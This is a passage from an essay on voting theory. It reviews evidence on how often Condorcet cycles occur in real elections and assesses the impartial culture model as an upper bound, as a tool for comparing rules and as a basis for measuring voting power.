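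Studies of this kind have found few cycles. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, reconstructed the preferences that could have produced the results of seven elections. In six of them, no admissible reconstruction contained a cycle. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, drew samples from national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States and rarely found a cycle. Members of the American Psychological Association do rank the candidates for its presidency. Regenwetter et al. (2007), in *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*, used four of these elections, each with five candidates, to compare the outcomes under Condorcet's, Borda's and plurality rules, and found an unexpected consensus among them.

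Survey results can depend on how the researcher converts ratings into preferences. Suppose 45 of 100 respondents rate A five points above B, 40 rate B twenty points above A, and the rest rate them equal. If any difference in ratings counts as a preference, A wins by 45 to 40. If a preference requires a difference of at least ten points, B wins by 40 to 0. Regenwetter and colleagues found in four real data sets that small changes to such a threshold could alter the majority ranking.

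Partial ballots cause the same problem. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, calculate Borda scores for the last three candidates in the Minneapolis election. The result depends on how many points a ballot that ranks only one of the three gives to each of the other two. Arab has the lowest score if they each get one point, Gordon if they each get half a point, and Worlobah if they get nothing.

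In the largest attempt to count cycles in national elections, Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. About 1,730 respondents per survey rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned higher ratings into preferences and equal ratings into indifference, and placed unrated parties last. Of the 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, only Peru's 2011 presidential election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. When they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups, that cycle disappeared, and Alejandro Toledo became the Condorcet winner in 97% of resampled data sets.

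Barbaro and Kurella also looked for cycles below the winner and found five among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates. The model with 13 equally likely weak orders, which allows ties like those in the survey, would give more than 400.

A survey can show that there is a Condorcet winner without showing who it is. In the German sample for 2013, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by 799 to 772, and a quarter of the resampled data sets reversed the result. But both parties beat the Greens comfortably, so every resampled data set still had a consistent majority ranking.

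Barbaro and Kurella cite a conflicting study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections. Most had no party that strictly beat all the others, although each had at least one that lost to none. Even complete ballots may misrepresent preferences if voters cast them strategically. Daniel Bochsler reported one of the few documented cycles, in a 2004 referendum in the Swiss canton of Bern, and argued that strategic voting might have created it.

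Nearly all of this evidence concerns elections between parties or candidates. In a legislature, someone can draft an amendment to create a cycle, so the low rates in elections don't apply to votes on bills.

### Models that fit the data better

Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann tested twelve models of voters against real rankings. Cycles occurred in 0.7% of the 883 three-candidate contests they extracted from 84 ranked-ballot elections, mostly in organisations with a few hundred to two thousand voters, and in 0.4% of the three-candidate contests they built from American election surveys. IC and IAC fitted poorly. The best fit came from a *spatial model*, which places voters and candidates in a space of opinions and has each voter rank the candidates by distance.

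In the fitted spatial model, the chance of a cycle is 5% with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000, falling roughly in proportion to 1/n. If voters are spread symmetrically around a centre, a large electorate prefers whichever of two candidates is nearer to it, so the majority ranking follows distance from the centre and cannot cycle. Random variation among voters can produce a cycle only if all three candidates are almost equally far from the centre. That takes two coincidences, each with a probability of order 1/√n, which gives a joint probability of order 1/n. Under IC the candidates are, in effect, always equally far from the centre, so the chance of a cycle does not fall as the electorate grows.

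The survey data show a similar structure. In the Dutch election of 2017, D66, a centre-left party, beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327 among Barbaro and Kurella's respondents, and the VVD beat GreenLeft by 376 to 368. Both margins are small, but a cycle would require both results to reverse, with GreenLeft beating the VVD and the VVD beating D66. The ranking that favours both reversals is GreenLeft, VVD, D66. IC assumes this ranking is as common as any other, but only 50 of the 938 respondents held it, because few people who favour the party on the left prefer the conservatives to the party in between.

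Barbaro and Kurella also test uniformity directly. They reject the hypothesis that voters are equally likely to place a party or candidate at any rank for 1,422 of the 1,429 parties and candidates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dual culture in which 40% of voters rank one alternative second would fail the same test and still produce almost as many cycles as IC. The Dutch example and the left–right pattern behind it explain much more.

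### Impartial culture as an upper bound

Gehrlein and Lepelley call it "extraordinarily unsurprising" that real preferences don't match IC. They claim that IC keeps every contest close, which makes paradoxes of majority rule more likely than they are in practice. If a paradox is rare under IC, it must be even rarer in real elections.

For cycles among three alternatives, the worst-case theorem supports this, within the limits already described, and the data are consistent with it. Gehrlein and Lepelley note that the bound applies only when the culture is not biased towards producing a cycle. A critic can object that this condition assumes much of the conclusion, since in a large electorate a cyclic culture makes a cycle almost certain. But surveys can check the condition, and five cycles in 8,099 triples suggest that it nearly always holds. When it does, the theorem rules out the other possibility,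 that chance alone makes cycles common in an electorate whose preferences are consistent on average.

The bound is less useful when there are many candidates. With three, it shows that cycles should be uncommon. With five it is 25% and with ten 49%, which are too high to rule out frequent cycles. The evidence that elections with many candidates usually have a Condorcet winner comes from ballots.

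For other paradoxes, IC may not be a bound. McCune and Wilson describe it as a "worst-case" environment in which unusual outcomes are relatively likely, but they also find environments in which such outcomes are more likely. They ask how often instant-runoff elects the *Borda loser* (the candidate with the lowest Borda score) or the candidate whom the most voters rank last. Besides IC and IAC, they simulate spatial models with 4,001 voters, in which opinion on an issue forms either a single cluster or two separate clusters of equal size. The table also includes real elections, which they reduced to three candidates with completed ballots, as in their study of negative participation.

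| Voters | Elects the Borda loser | Elects the candidate with most last places |
|---|---|---|
| IC | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| IAC | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| One issue, one cluster | 1.7% | 0% |
| One issue, two clusters | 8.9% | 0% |
| Two issues, two clusters on each | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| United States, 401 elections | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Australia, 325 elections | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Scotland, 1,128 elections | 1.5% | 9.0% |

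With two clusters on each of two issues, the Borda loser wins more than four times as often as under IC. To see how polarisation does this, suppose that 48 of 100 voters rank the candidates BCA, 30 ACB, 21 CAB and one CBA. One camp favours B, while A and C split the other. C would beat either rival head to head, but is eliminated for having the fewest first places. A then beats B by 51 to 49, despite having the lowest Borda score, at 81 against 97 for B and 122 for C. This result does not require all three head-to-head contests to be close, so making every contest close does not give the worst case.

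IC can also make an outcome almost impossible in a large electorate. A candidate can be the first choice of a majority and still have the most last places, if most of the remaining voters rank them last. Under IC, each of the three candidates gets about a third of the first places when the electorate is large, so the chance of this tends to zero. Under IAC it is exactly 1/72, or about 1.4%. This is the difference between two of McCune and Wilson's results, the 49/768 chance that instant-runoff elects the candidate with the most last places and the 115/2304 chance that it does so without a first-round majority.

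In real elections the Borda loser wins less often than under IC, but the Scottish figure for last places is a little more than two standard errors above the IC figure. Most of the Scottish elections fill several seats, and parties run several candidates each. When McCune and Wilson keep only one candidate per party, the rate drops to 3.4%. The upper-bound argument therefore has to be made separately for each paradox, by showing that close contests cause it. Gehrlein and Lepelley confine their claim to paradoxes that involve majority comparisons, but even there it has exceptions, such as the positional rules that elect a Condorcet loser more often under IAC than under IC.

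### Equal terms and single causes

A second defence of IC is that it makes voting rules easier to compare. An election normally uses one rule, and its published totals are seldom enough to determine the result under another. Gehrlein and Lepelley quote Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, who found that the chance of identifying a Condorcet winner from such totals is "often small if not zero". Comparing rules on real voters therefore requires reconstructing their rankings, which involves choices that IC avoids. IC also favours no candidate, and anyone can check the calculation.

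Treating candidates equally does not guarantee a fair comparison of rules, though. In the polarised models, plurality sometimes elects the Borda loser less often than instant-runoff does, because the plurality winner tends to be the only candidate in their camp. That candidate is often far from most voters, and plurality does much worse when judged by the average distance between voters and the winner. A ranking of rules can change with both the culture and the standard of success, and IC cannot distinguish many of the rules at all by their vulnerability to coalitional manipulation. Gehrlein and Lepelley recommend checking whether a comparison holds under several models, which is good advice but makes IC one test among several.

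Simple models can also isolate causes, because the modeller can change one assumption and hold the rest fixed. In dual cultures, for instance, cycles are rarer when a large majority of voters rank the same alternative second. The voters are independent in every case, so dependence between them cannot explain the difference.

Gehrlein and Lepelley apply the same reasoning to the drop from 8.77% under IC to 6.25% under IAC. Both models are balanced on every pair, but only IAC makes voters' rankings dependent, so they take dependence to be the cause. This is partly right, but not every kind of dependence makes cycles rarer. In an electorate of couples where partners always share a ranking and each couple draws its ranking under IC, votes are strongly dependent. Yet the majorities are those of an IC electorate half the size, so the limit is still 8.77%. Cycles become rarer under IAC because its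 dependence links all voters. IAC is equivalent to drawing a single culture for everyone, and almost all such cultures are tilted.

### The argument from ignorance

The theory of voting power needs a different defence, since a bound on paradoxes does not help allocate votes. Felsenthal and Machover argue that people writing a constitution should ignore voters' opinions when assessing how much influence its rules give each voter. Opinions and alliances change, while the rules may last for centuries. If nothing distinguishes one division of the voters from another, all divisions should count equally, as IC assumes.

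Their earliest example is Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that each state's members of the House of Representatives would vote as a bloc and that the large states would dominate. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that with the 65 votes of the first House, the blocs' power would have been almost exactly proportional to their size, so Martin had no grounds for complaint. The blocs never formed, and the House divided by party, region and economic interest instead. The example supports ignoring forecasts, because nobody in 1787 could have included the later parties in a measure of power. It also shows that an a priori calculation may itself rest on a forecast, in this case that the states would vote as blocs.

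The main objection is that ignorance does not lead to a single model. IAC also treats voters alike and alternatives alike, so it can also be said to assume nothing. Yet the two models give different results for cycles, and their results for voting power differ far more. In a vote among a million people, a voter's chance of being decisive is one in a million under IAC and about one in 1,250 under IC. Ignorance alone therefore gives a constitution-writer no basis for choosing between them.

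Independence is also a strong assumption to make about voters one knows nothing about. Anyone who takes IC as a statement of belief about a million voters must be 95% sure that between 49.9% and 50.1% of them will vote yes. If 600,000 of the first 900,000 votes are yes, this person must still give the next vote a 50% chance of being yes. Someone who knew nothing about the voters would learn from the count. An IAC observer does learn from it, and would now put the chance of another yes at two thirds.

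Felsenthal and Machover reply that IAC is the model with the hidden assumption. It gives every voter the same probability of voting yes, which they say treats voters like "identical clones". They conclude that the Shapley-Shubik index, derived this way, is not truly a priori.

IAC has another defect as an expression of ignorance, which is that adding a third candidate changes the probabilities for the contest between the first two. With only A and B running, every share of voters preferring A to B is equally likely. When C is added, that share becomes the sum of three of the six ranking shares, which has the density 30x²(1 − x)². At one half, this density is 1.875, compared with 1 when only A and B run, so a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote between A and B almost doubles. Under IC, adding candidates does not change the contest between A and B.

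A defender of IC can answer the objection about learning by no longer claiming that IC describes anyone's beliefs. The Banzhaf measure is then the share of possible divisions in which a vote would matter, which is a fact about the rules, like the number of seats or the required majority. This position is consistent, and it suits comparisons between members of one council, whom the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik measures rank in the same order. It is less convincing when the measure is used to recommend voting weights for districts of different sizes. The square-root rule is meant to give citizens equal influence. If that means each citizen's vote would matter in the same share of possible divisions, most of which look nothing like a real vote, it is unclear why citizens should want it. Election results from districts of different sizes support weights much closer to proportional.

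### Is the measurement of power a theory?

In 2003 the economist Max Albert took this doubt further in *The Voting Power Approach: Measurement without Theory*, arguing that the theory of power indices has no testable implications about how anyone votes. In his view, the theory, seen as science, is a branch of probability theory that political scientists can safely ignore. For example, no election result could refute the statement that Luxembourg had zero power in 1958, because it follows from the voting weights and a definition.

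In his reply, *The Voting Power Approach: A Theory of Measurement*, Christian List accepted that the theory makes no predictions, but argued that it is still useful as a theory of measurement, which can supplement theories that do predict or evaluate. An index of income inequality also predicts nothing, but without one nobody could test whether inequality slows growth or argue about how much inequality is fair. Similarly, researchers could use a measure of voting power to test whether governments with more of it secure more of the European Union's budget.

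List's reply seems right about what such an index can do, but Albert still has a good point. An inequality index summarises incomes that people receive, whereas a power index summarises divisions that mostly never happen, and different power indices weight those divisions differently. To choose between power indices, we need a reason from outside the mathematics. It could be a principle about what citizens are owed, or evidence about how votes vary together, such as a budget study that worked better with one index than another.

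Aki Lehtinen and Jaakko Kuorikoski offer a more general test in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory* (2007). They argue that a false assumption is not in itself a fault in a model. Whether it matters depends on what the model is meant to explain, so a critic should show that the particular result depends on the assumption. Some results would still hold under a more realistic one.

By this standard, the fact that people don't choose their rankings at random is not an objection to IC. Critics of the square-root rule meet the standard because the rule fails once a common swing moves whole districts. IC's lack of realism doesn't affect the theorem that Borda's rule never elects a Condorcet loser, because the theorem holds for every possible tally. The standard also applies to defenders of IC. McCune and Wilson's findings on Borda losers show that a probability calculated under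 IC may be small because of that assumption, and anyone who relies on such a probability has to show that it isn't.
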